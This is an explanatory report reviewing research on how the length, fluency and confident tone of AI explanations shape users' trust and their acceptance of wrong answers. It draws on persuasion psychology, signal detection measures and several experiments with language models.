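# How the length, fluency and confident tone of AI explanations affect trust among novices and experts

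## What a surface cue is and how its effect is measured

AI systems usually explain their answers. Many users lack the knowledge or time to check an explanation, so they also judge it by its length, fluency and confident tone. Psychologists studied the same habit in people's responses to speeches and advertisements long before language models came into use. Researchers now study whether these features lead people to accept wrong AI answers as readily as right ones, and whether experts are less affected than novices.

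The experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) included a physics question in which a 1.5 kg cart runs into a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. What do the two carts have in common immediately afterwards? The right answer is velocity. An AI system that wrongly answers "linear momentum" could word its answer in different ways. A short version might be, "I am not sure, but possibly linear momentum, because collisions conserve momentum." A long version might be, "The answer is clearly linear momentum. In every collision, the total momentum before equals the total momentum after. Once the carts lock together they form a single moving body, and the momentum that the first cart brought with it now belongs to both. The two carts therefore have the same linear momentum."

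Both versions are wrong for the same reason. The carts move at the same speed, so the cart with three times the mass has three times the momentum. The long version adds a true statement about total momentum, which has no bearing on how much each cart has. A physics teacher would notice the error in the last sentence. A reader who last studied momentum at sixteen would find the long version fuller, smoother and more confident, but would learn nothing more about the carts from it. The difference in wording could help that reader judge the answer only if this particular system tended to write long, confident explanations when it was right and short, hedged ones when it was wrong.

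### Cues and their validity

A surface cue is a feature of an explanation that a writer can change without changing whether the answer is right. This report covers length, fluency and confident tone. Fluency, which psychologists call processing fluency, is how easily people read and understand a text. It differs from polish, since an elegant sentence can be hard to read. Confident tone is wording that expresses certainty, such as "clearly" or "I am sure", regardless of how likely the answer is to be right.

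The two cart explanations differ in all of these features at once, so if readers preferred the long one, nobody could tell which feature caused the preference. Experiments therefore have to vary the features independently. Steyvers and colleagues combined three levels of expressed certainty with three lengths, the shortest being a bare statement of the model's confidence, which gave them nine styles of explanation to compare.

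Length is the difficult case because a longer explanation often contains more reasons. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, list three ways any feature of a message can change people's minds: it can work as an argument, work as a cue, or alter how much thought people give to the arguments. An extra paragraph may supply a good reason, impress readers simply by making the explanation longer, or give attentive readers another place to catch a mistake. Only the second of these is strictly a cue effect, and an experiment that simply compares long explanations with short ones can't separate it from the others.

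Relying on a cue can be reasonable, depending on cue validity, which is how well the cue tracks correctness in a given set of answers. If 80% of confidently worded answers are right but only 50% of hedged ones are, a reader who cannot check the content is better off preferring the confident ones. If both kinds are right 65% of the time, this preference doesn't help, and if the confident answers are right less often, it does harm. Cue validity can change with the system, the subject or the difficulty of the questions.

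In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain how people learn such rules. Experts tend to be correct, so people learn from repeated experience to infer "if expert, then correct". Chaiken and Ledgerwood also list "argument length equals argument strength" among the everyday rules. That rule might work for human writers, who seldom write three careful paragraphs on a subject they know nothing about. A language model produces three paragraphs about as readily as one sentence, so the rule may not carry over.

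People can tell better cues from worse ones, at least when the issue matters to them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues (1998) in which college students learned that 80 per cent of students favoured, or opposed, a new examination policy. Some read that the figure came from a poll of 1,000 students, and others read that it came from a poll of ten. Students who expected the policy to affect them gave the large poll more weight. The others followed the majority regardless of the poll's size.

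Readers of AI answers seldom have a direct indication of reliability, such as the sample size of a poll. Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if tone provided that information. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, with hedged wording where that probability was low and confident wording where it was high. In this subset, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than participants who had read the model's default explanations. Developers could therefore make confident tone a more valid cue, which would help readers even if they knew no more about the subject.

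### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise every message they receive. On what they call the central route, a person weighs the arguments and relates them to prior knowledge. On the peripheral route, the person relies on a simpler cue, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. The central route requires both motivation and ability. Motivation grows with personal stakes, while ability depends on distraction, how comprehensible the message is and how much the person already knows about the topic. As either motivation or ability falls, people rely relatively more on cues.

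For AI answers, the most important case is a reader with high motivation but low ability. Petty and Cacioppo expect such a reader to want to examine the arguments, fail, and rely on shortcuts instead. A patient reading an AI explanation of her own diagnosis has good reason to think hard, but may still be unable to tell a sound argument about dosage from an unsound one. Telling her to read more carefully would address her motivation, which is already high, rather than her ability.

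Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction between systematic processing, which is effortful attention to the arguments, and heuristic processing, which applies simple rules to easily noticed features. She supported it with an experiment that varied the number of arguments and the likability of the speaker. In her account, simple rules take less effort but lead people to wrongly accept some conclusions and wrongly reject others that they would have judged correctly under scrutiny. Chaiken and Ledgerwood add that people work on a judgment until they are as confident as they want to be for the occasion, and that they try heuristic processing first. On this account, a long and assured explanation can give readers the confidence they want before they begin checking it.

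Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) noted that the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model both propose two qualitatively different routes to persuasion. The models differ on whether both routes can operate at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the elaboration likelihood model as treating the routes as mutually exclusive. This seems slightly unfair to Petty and Cacioppo, who describe a continuum in which cues gradually lose relative importance as people think more. But the heuristic-systematic model does give a fuller account of how cues and content combine.

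The best illustration is a 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount. Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The text came either from *Consumer Reports*, a respected testing magazine, or from a shop's promotional pamphlet, and its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Participants who believed that their opinion hardly mattered followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. Those who believed that their opinion would count relied on the arguments alone when these clearly contradicted the source, and on both when the two agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced how these participants judged the arguments themselves.

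Given that last result, careful reading may protect novices less than one would hope. An argument that a specialist finds plainly bad may look ambiguous to a novice, and the cue then biases how the novice reads it.

Applying these findings to AI answers requires some caution. The classic experiments measured opinions, often those of undergraduates, on matters such as whether a university should change its calendar. Petty and Cacioppo observe that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense, but an answer about colliding carts can be. A persuasion experiment may therefore show that a cue changes people's opinions without showing whether it makes them more likely to be wrong.

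### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Measuring a surface cue's effect requires separate counts for correct and wrong AI answers. Acceptance is the share of AI answers that an evaluator, meaning anyone who judges them, agrees with, adopts or rates as correct. Discernment is acceptance of correct answers minus acceptance of wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. If a study reports only acceptance across all answers, readers can't determine discernment or overreliance.

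Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with decisions on uncertain evidence, adds a distinction between how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it applies wherever people must discriminate between two types of stimuli, and right and wrong AI answers are two such types. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the evaluator with some inner impression of plausibility. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the evaluator accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Two numbers then describe the evaluator:

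d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Hits are the proportion of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and false alarms are the proportion of wrong answers accepted. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the evaluator's average impression of correct answers and their average impression of wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the evaluator's threshold for accepting an answer. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two averages, and when c is negative, the evaluator leans towards accepting.

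In a hypothetical study, two comparable groups of evaluators judge the same set of answers, 60% of which are correct. One group sees plain explanations, and the other sees those explanations rewritten to be longer and more confident.

| | Plain explanations | Longer, surer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | 80% | 88% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 50% | 62% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 26 points |
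| Sensitivity d' | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Criterion c | −0.42 | −0.74 |
| Accurate judgments per 100 answers | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers | 20 | about 25 |
| Correct answers rejected per 100 answers | 12 | about 7 |

For the second column, z(88%) is 1.175 and z(62%) is 0.305. Their difference is 0.87, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.74. Sensitivity has barely changed, so the evaluators can tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they say yes more often to both.

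Overall accuracy does not show this change, because the evaluators now accept about five more wrong answers per hundred and reject about five fewer right ones, and the two cancel out. Whether the change matters depends on the consequences of each error. Either error does little harm when the answer is a film recommendation, but when it is a drug dose, one can be much more harmful than the other.

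The gains and losses cancel only because 60 per cent of the answers were correct. If only 30 per cent were correct, the same shift in acceptance would lower accuracy from 59 to 53 per cent, and if 90 per cent were correct, it would raise accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models the taking of AI advice in these terms, similarly concludes that a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate, but can worsen it when the person is. A cue that makes people lenient may therefore look harmless in a test on easy questions but lower accuracy on hard ones.

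In the example, discernment falls by four points while d' rises slightly. This happens because a given rise in percentage points is a larger step on the bell curve near 100% than near 50%, so the rise from 80 to 88 counts for more in d' than in a plain subtraction. With differences this small, researchers could support either conclusion by choosing the measure that favors it. Reporting both acceptance rates avoids this problem.

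Many experiments ask for a degree of confidence rather than a yes or no. Their usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that an evaluator rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect discrimination yields 1. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues with default explanations, 122 people recruited online reached average values between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities reached about 0.75 to 0.78. A cue that added ten points to every rating would not change the AUC, because the order of the ratings would stay the same. Experiments therefore also need to measure average confidence, or its distance from the actual rate of correct answers (calibration).

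### Trust, agreement and error detection

Researchers often ask people whether they trust an AI system and treat the reply as evidence of what they would do with a wrong answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral scenario with a picture, an AI verdict on it and the step-by-step reasoning behind the verdict. Such reasoning is one kind of reasoning display, which means any reasoning shown with an answer, whether it is a raw trace of the model's working, a summary of that trace or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. The workers were asked separately whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

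Trust, acceptance and error detection can diverge, as trust and error detection did in this experiment. Somebody may spot a contradiction in the reasoning and still agree with the verdict because they already held that opinion. This counts as acceptance, though the AI may not have caused it. Somebody else may distrust AI systems in general but adopt the answer for lack of a better one. Error detection, like acceptance, needs two counts, one for flawed reasoning and one for sound reasoning, because a person who flags many errors may be perceptive or just suspicious. Park and colleagues' participants reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the reasoning chains that contained none.

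### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert has trained, tested or professional knowledge of the subject of the answer. Anyone without that knowledge is a novice, even if they are highly educated in other subjects. For example, a heart surgeon is a novice on contract law, and so is a machine-learning engineer who understands how language models work.

Studies identify experts by self-rating, degree, test score or professional practice, which measure different things. A self-rating records what people believe about their own knowledge. A degree records training, which may be decades old or in a neighbouring field. A test score measures current knowledge, but only of what the test covers. Professional practice brings experience with real cases, though a practitioner may never have seen the kind of case used in the study. A sample of "experts" by one of these measures may therefore not qualify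 by the others.

Self-rating is the easiest way to separate novices from experts, but the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues give reason to doubt it. After the task, participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each of ten subjects, and the researchers divided them at 50 per cent. With explanations from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, those who rated themselves higher had an AUC of 0.600 and the rest 0.579, but the data gave no real evidence that the groups differed. When participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, on questions where the model scored 39 per cent, which suggests that few knew the subjects well. The comparison was therefore probably between more and less self-assured novices, and it does not show that expertise is no help.

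An expert may resist a cue by discounting it, which means giving it less weight than usual, or by outweighing it, which means giving it the usual weight but having stronger evidence from the content. The two look the same when the expert can settle the question. When the content leaves the question open, an expert who only outweighs a confident tone will be as susceptible to it as anyone else. Motivated readers of the XT-100 description behaved this way. They followed the arguments over the source when the arguments were clear, but the source influenced them again when the arguments were unclear.

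## Explanation length

An explanation can be longer because it has more words, more reasons or more details that a reader can check, and most long explanations have more of all three. For example, an AI system might wrongly answer that two carts joined in a collision have the same linear momentum. It might then add, "So when we ask what the carts have in common after the collision, the answer is their linear momentum," which only repeats the answer. "No outside force acts on the carts, so no momentum is lost" adds a reason that is true but irrelevant. "At 3 metres per second, each cart has a momentum of 4.5 kg m/s" adds a checkable detail. A reader who knows the carts' masses and remembers that momentum is mass times speed can work out that the heavier cart has 4.5 kg m/s and the lighter one only 1.5, so the answer must be wrong.

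A longer explanation may add only words, or it may also add reasons or checkable details. Extra words alone are purely a surface cue. An added reason may deserve some weight, and a checkable detail can even give a reader evidence that an answer is wrong, if the reader knows enough to check it.

The rule of thumb that longer arguments are stronger saves effort. Anyone can see how long a message is, but Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) point out in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that noticing differences in the quality of its arguments often takes careful reading.

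### Number of arguments

Petty and Cacioppo published the classic test of this rule in 1984. According to Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!*, undergraduates read an editorial that supported a campus policy with either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. The readers' personal involvement was either high or low. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, the policy was a graduation examination, and the students learned that it would begin either the next year or in ten years. They rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

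Among students with little at stake, nine arguments persuaded more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students with more at stake, nine strong arguments persuaded more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded less than three weak ones. The first group seems to have used the number of arguments as a cue, while the second found something else to object to in each additional weak argument.

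The reassuring half of this result depends on how Petty and Cacioppo defined "strong". *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that they called a message strong if people told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. An invalid message could meet that definition. Nine plausible but mistaken arguments for a wrong AI answer might therefore count as strong, and careful readers might find them more convincing than three such arguments.

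Nine arguments normally take up more space than three, so it is unclear from this design whether the less involved students noticed the number of arguments or just the amount of text.

Other experiments did not find the same pattern. When Chaiken compared six arguments with two, the number mattered to readers who expected to discuss the topic later but not to those who did not, which is close to the reverse of the 1984 result for uninvolved readers. Perhaps her uninvolved readers did not need the number of arguments as a cue because they already knew whether the speaker was likable. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three, and gave students a greater stake in the issue by letting them vote on their own final examination questions. It found no significant main effect on any measure.

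Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala offer one reason why extra arguments may achieve little. In their first experiment, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Nine arguments made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. Attitudes to the coffee were slightly more favourable, and interest in trying it did not change. In the second experiment, 374 people read one or ten positive restaurant reviews by the same reviewer, and the extra reviews made no difference to attitudes or interest. In the third, 969 people read between one and ten reviews, and suspicion of bias rose with the second review. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a journal article on the same effect, describes this impression of bias as one of persuasive intent.

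Readers of AI answers may not draw that second inference. A customer can easily imagine why a reviewer would praise the same restaurant ten times, but many users would see no motive for a chatbot to give nine arguments about momentum. The system would then seem expert without raising the suspicion that normally offsets that impression. This is a guess, since the participants were judging human sources on matters of taste.

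### Padding without new reasons

People find a psychological explanation more satisfying when it mentions the brain, even if the mention adds nothing. In the original experiments on this effect, the versions with neuroscience were always longer, so readers may have preferred more text. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tried to separate the effect of neuroscience from that of length, and came close to testing padding by itself.

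The method section of their first study lists 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers, 381 people in all, although the abstract gives 322. Each participant read about four psychological findings, such as babies' ability to do simple arithmetic, with one explanation for each. The good explanations came from the original researchers or from textbooks, while the bad ones were circular restatements of the finding. The experimenters lengthened explanations without neuroscience by adding superfluous psychological wording, and shortened those with neuroscience. Participants rated their satisfaction from −3 to +3.

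Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The two effects were independent, so length does not account for the appeal of neuroscience, though it has some appeal of its own. Quality mattered more than either, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and circular ones −0.13. The difference between long and short explanations was about a third of the difference between good and circular ones. The best-fitting statistical model included no interaction between length and quality, so there was no sign that extra length helped good and circular explanations by different amounts.

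The four findings, taken separately, show a suggestive pattern. The figures below are regression coefficients, and a larger one means a larger effect on ratings.

| Finding to be explained | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Babies' arithmetic | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Attentional blink (a brief lapse in attention) | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gender differences in spatial reasoning | 0.23 | 0.17 |
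| Seeing and imagining objects | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Length mattered most where readers were worst at telling a good explanation from a circular one. For seeing and imagining, the good and circular explanations differed by only a few words, and several participants in a later study remarked that they seemed the same. One would expect this pattern if people use cues such as length when the content doesn't show them which explanation is better. But the pattern could easily be chance, because there were only four findings, the length effect was statistically significant for only the last of them, and the best-fitting model did not include a separate length effect for each.

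A second study shows that a cue can do harm when it accompanies only bad explanations. Participants compared the short versions of a good explanation and a circular one, and either chose the better one or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5 per cent of trials when neither explanation mentioned neuroscience, 72 per cent when both did, and 51.7 per cent when only the circular one did. Weisberg and colleagues did not run the same test with length, but padding that appeared mainly on wrong answers might well have a similar effect.

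The length result warrants caution because participants rated their satisfaction and never had to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers also did not test participants' knowledge of psychology, so the half of the online workers who reported an advanced degree cannot count as domain experts. Women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 against −0.03), but men did not (0.27 against 0.33), and the researchers could not explain the difference.

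Other evidence on padding is mixed. Weisberg and colleagues report that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that adding superfluous social psychology to explanations did not raise their ratings, though adding superfluous neuroscience did. The social psychology may have seemed less relevant, which would suggest that padding raises ratings only if it seems to belong in the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer review study by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which people judged longer reviews more persuasive and informative than shorter ones containing the same information.

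### Length in AI explanations

Steyvers and colleagues studied the length of explanations written by language models. Their 301 participants were all native English speakers living in the United States. In the first experiment, 122 participants read default explanations. In the second, 179 read explanations in nine styles that varied in length and stated certainty. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions in ten academic subjects, and others judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. In the second experiment, each question appeared about equally often in every style, so length did not help predict whether an answer was right.

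To get long explanations, the researchers gave the models no instruction about length, and to get short ones they asked for as few words as possible. The median long explanation was 115 words and the median short one 34 for GPT-3.5, compared with 64 and 24 for PaLM 2, and 95 and 24 for GPT-4o. A statement of certainty alone, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", was about nine words.

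Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the bare statement. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none, and the researchers treat anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was 25 for long against short explanations and above 100 for short explanations against bare statements. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, so even a small difference can have a large Bayes factor.

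Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, the chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if the two were equal as if they differed. Longer explanations seem to have raised confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as if participants had lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. Both averages were below the 0.59 to 0.60 that other participants reached with default explanations, possibly because the wording in the second experiment expressed certainty or doubt regardless of how likely the model was to be right.

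Even with default explanations, the participants' AUC was lower than the models' own by 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o. Each model had useful information about its own reliability that its explanations did not convey to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length. Their data support this only in part, because the long explanations did not contain the same reasons as the short ones. For the cart question, where the model had correctly chosen velocity, the short, confident explanation contains the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions". The long, confident one gives a true reason, that the carts have different masses and so cannot have equal momentum or kinetic energy, which rules out two of the other options. A physics teacher would have good reason to prefer it.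 The AUC results show that these participants could not use the additional content to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a domain expert might have.

Stated certainty had a more consistent effect than length. Confidence rose as stated certainty went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and again from "somewhat sure" to "sure", with a Bayes factor above 100 at each step for each of the three models. The Bayes factor of 25 for long versus short explanations comes from all three data sets combined.

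In the simulation that matched wording to the model's internal probability, two cut-off points separated hedged, "somewhat sure" and confident wording. The evidence that this helped participants distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate for PaLM 2, at 6.48. Participants' confidence in the model also came closer to its actual accuracy, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

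That is unsurprising, because most participants knew little about the subjects. They chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of multiple-choice responses and were about as accurate as the model. With GPT-3.5 they scored 51 per cent and the model 52, and with PaLM 2 they scored 45 per cent and the model 47. The study is therefore evidence about novices. It also used old models, which got only about half of the questions right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. A current model would probably answer more of them correctly, so the same preference for long explanations would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers on this test, though not necessarily on harder questions.

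A more recent experiment suggests that the relation between length and error detection may not be linear. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser appraisal, a widely used test of critical thinking. Each item came with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. Eight of the outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards sorted them into short, medium and long thirds.

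The researchers estimated statistically that participants caught 54 per cent of wrong outputs of medium length, but only 25 per cent of short ones and 31 per cent of long ones. The table shows the same estimates as acceptance and discernment.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct outputs | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
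| 95% interval for wrong outputs | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |
| Discernment | −4 points | 35 points | 10 points |

The differences look large, but they depend on only seven wrong outputs. With short outputs, people accepted wrong conclusions slightly more often than right ones. The seven wrong outputs were spread over three lengths, so at least one column depends on no more than two of them. A single medium-length item with an obvious contradiction could have produced much of the advantage for medium length. The analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few wrong outputs it cannot reliably separate the effect of length from the peculiarities of individual items. The interval for medium outputs also overlaps both of the others. A sample this small can suggest that medium length deserves a proper test, but it cannot establish that medium length is best or identify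 the best word count.

The kind of error also matters. The planted conclusions contradicted sound reasoning, so participants could catch them by noticing the mismatch, and some wrote that the analysis seemed fine until a switch at the end. A short analysis may contain too little to contradict the conclusion, and a long one may tire readers before they reach it. Under either explanation, length would change how people read rather than signal quality. Many wrong AI answers have no such mismatch, because the mistake is in the reasoning and the conclusion follows from it.

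The two AI studies conflict less than they seem to. The shortest output in the 2026 experiment had 42 words, which is longer than the median short explanation from any of the models that Steyvers and colleagues used. Its "medium" outputs were about as long as the typical long explanation from PaLM 2. The participants also differed. Friedman and colleagues recruited people with jobs in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare, most of whom regularly did analytical work. That background doesn't establish skill at formal reasoning problems, and the researchers did not report how participants would have done on the items without AI.

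### Isolating the effect of padding

Friedman and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare outputs of different lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words, with the same information in each. To also separate padding from added reasons, researchers could start with a set of right and wrong answers, each with a short explanation, and write three longer versions of equal word count. One would repeat the content of the short version, another would add a reason, and the third would add a detail that readers could check. People who know the subject would then confirm that the repetitive version contained no new reasons or mistakes.

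The shorter and longer versions would have to sound equally confident and, as far as possible, be equally easy to read. Ease of reading is harder to control, because repetition can make a text easier to follow. Assigning the versions at random would ensure that length was unrelated to correctness.

Padding alone would be raising acceptance if people accepted more answers with the repetitive explanation than with the short one. If the increase were about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, the padding would be acting purely as a surface cue. If acceptance rose only with the added reason, people would be responding to the argument, whether or not it was a good one. If they accepted fewer wrong answers with the repetitive explanation, it would most likely be because the extra reading gave them more chance to notice the mistake.

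The researchers would learn the most about expertise from the version with a checkable detail. Domain experts should reject more wrong answers when the explanation includes a figure they can check, whereas novices may treat the figure as just more text. To test this, the researchers would have to measure every participant's knowledge of the subject beforehand.

Such an experiment would also need far more data than Friedman and colleagues had, which was about 56 judgments of wrong outputs for each length. Suppose people accept 50 per cent of wrong answers with the short explanation and 60 per cent with the padded one. Researchers would need about 385 judgments of wrong answers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If the rise were only five points, they would need about 1,560 for each version. The judgments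 would have to cover many different questions, and researchers would need more of them if each person's judgments tended to be similar.

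## Fluency

A physicist might describe two carts that collide and stick together by writing, "In a perfectly inelastic collision the bodies acquire a common velocity, total momentum being invariant in the absence of external impulse." The sentence is grammatical, and another physicist would read it easily, but someone who last studied physics at school would have to stop at "inelastic", "invariant" and "impulse". "Carts stick, then same speed both" uses only familiar words, but its grammar is poor.

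Polish means well-formed, coherent language, and simplicity means common words and few ideas. Both are properties of the text, but fluency, or ease of reading, also depends on the reader and on how the text is presented. The physicist's sentence is polished but not simple, and it is fluent for a physicist but not for a novice. Even a polished, simple sentence can be hard to read in pale yellow on white.

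Polish and simplicity both tend to make text easier to read. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, list repetition, familiar structure, visual contrast, rhyme and coherence among the things that make information easier to process. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, add legible handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell these sources of fluency apart. In an experiment with 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found that jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined the terms.

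### Ease as a sign of truth

People are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen or heard before. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which participants heard 40 statements and later heard a second set of 40, half of them repeats. They rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true than the new ones. People may remember a statement and take the repetition as confirmation, but the effect also occurs with statements they don't recognise. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth because they don't know its source.

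In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied the colour of text to test whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the less visible statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the clearly visible ones true significantly more often.

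The colour of a sentence has no bearing on whether its claim about Osorno's location is true, so this is a very clean test of fluency. But the effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of the average effect of repeating a statement.

People can also learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants first judged statements whose truth was known and whose legibility varied with colour contrast. For one group, all the easily legible statements were true, and for another they were all false. The second group then judged new statements true more often when they were hard to read. The learned association also carried over from colour contrast to repetition. Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people ordinarily associate ease with truth because they have experienced the two together. They argue that relying on ease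 is justified as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true.

Ease of processing may also help readers judge an argument, because coherent material is easier to process than material that contradicts itself (Schwarz, 2018). It could help with AI answers too, if the wrong ones tended to contain contradictions like those that Friedman and colleagues planted in their GPT-5 outputs. But a language model can also write a coherent case for a wrong answer, in sentences about as smooth as those it writes for a right one. Ease would then be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

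Regular exposure to fluent text may weaken the effect. Reber and Unkelbach cite work by Hansen and colleagues (2008) in which ease influenced judgments of truth most when it was unexpected, following a run of moderately difficult statements. Someone who reads AI prose all day may no longer find its smoothness surprising, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI answers.

### Easy science texts

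In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave laypeople scientific arguments that were easy or difficult to understand. The easy arguments persuaded them more, and left them more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to ask an expert. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and three colleagues found that readers agreed more and were more confident after reading real articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. The researchers suggest that the simplified articles may have given readers the impression that they already had a fairly complete picture, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

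The loss of interest in expert advice could matter more than the extra agreement. A patient who slightly overrates an AI answer may still learn it is wrong if she shows it to a doctor, but she may not consult one if the answer also makes her feel able to judge it herself.

A later experiment, reported in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021), shows how prior beliefs affect this. It studied students who firmly believed that human activity, not nature, is the main cause of climate change. To keep out people with relevant training, the researchers excluded students of subjects such as geology, biology and meteorology. Of the 66 participants, they dropped 19 whose beliefs did not fit and four because of technical problems, leaving 43. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two gave a human cause of climate change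 (methane emissions or forest clearance), and two gave a natural one (solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit). The difficult versions used technical terms and abbreviations, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. Students answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
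| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording increased agreement only when the claim fitted what the students already believed. The evidence that wording mattered more for those claims was fairly weak when measured by agreement after reading (p = .066), but clearer when measured by confidence and the wish to consult an expert.

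Students' agreement with the human causes barely changed from before to after reading an easy text (5.58 to 5.63), but fell by half a point after a difficult one. Difficulty seems to have made them doubt something they already believed. They were also more aware of difficulty than of ease. When asked to justify their judgment, over a third mentioned how comprehensible the text was after reading a difficult one, compared with 14 per cent or fewer after an easy one.

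These students already believed the better-supported claims, so easy wording widened the gap between their agreement with sound claims and with unsound ones. This apparent improvement in discernment depended on the students having been right to begin with. Among people who thought the sun was to blame, easy wording might have raised agreement with unsound claims relative to sound ones.

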